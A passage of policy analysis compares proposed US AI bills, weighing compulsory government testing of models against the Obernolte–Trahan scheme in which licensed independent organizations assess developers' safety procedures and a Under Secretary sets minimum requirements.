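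Hawley and Blumenthal reply differently, arguing that compulsory access is how the government would learn to test models. Officials cannot develop good methods for models they are not allowed to examine, and a voluntary scheme lets a company withdraw whenever the results might embarrass it. This argument is persuasive for a first step but less so for a complete policy, since a company could release a model that had done badly while the government was still learning.

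Obernolte and Trahan's bill would have IVOs assess the developer as well as its models. Even without a perfect test of what a model might do, an IVO can check whether the developer monitors its own agents, protects its weights from theft and follows its stated rules. Good procedures don't guarantee a safe model, but bad procedures are easier to detect than a model's hidden abilities. Under the bill, an IVO loses its licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete.

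That leaves a great deal to the Under Secretary, who would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments. If the science is as immature as objectors claim, the requirements may be so general that every large developer already meets them. The bill requires the Under Secretary to review the framework rules at least once a year but sets no deadline for including a number in them.
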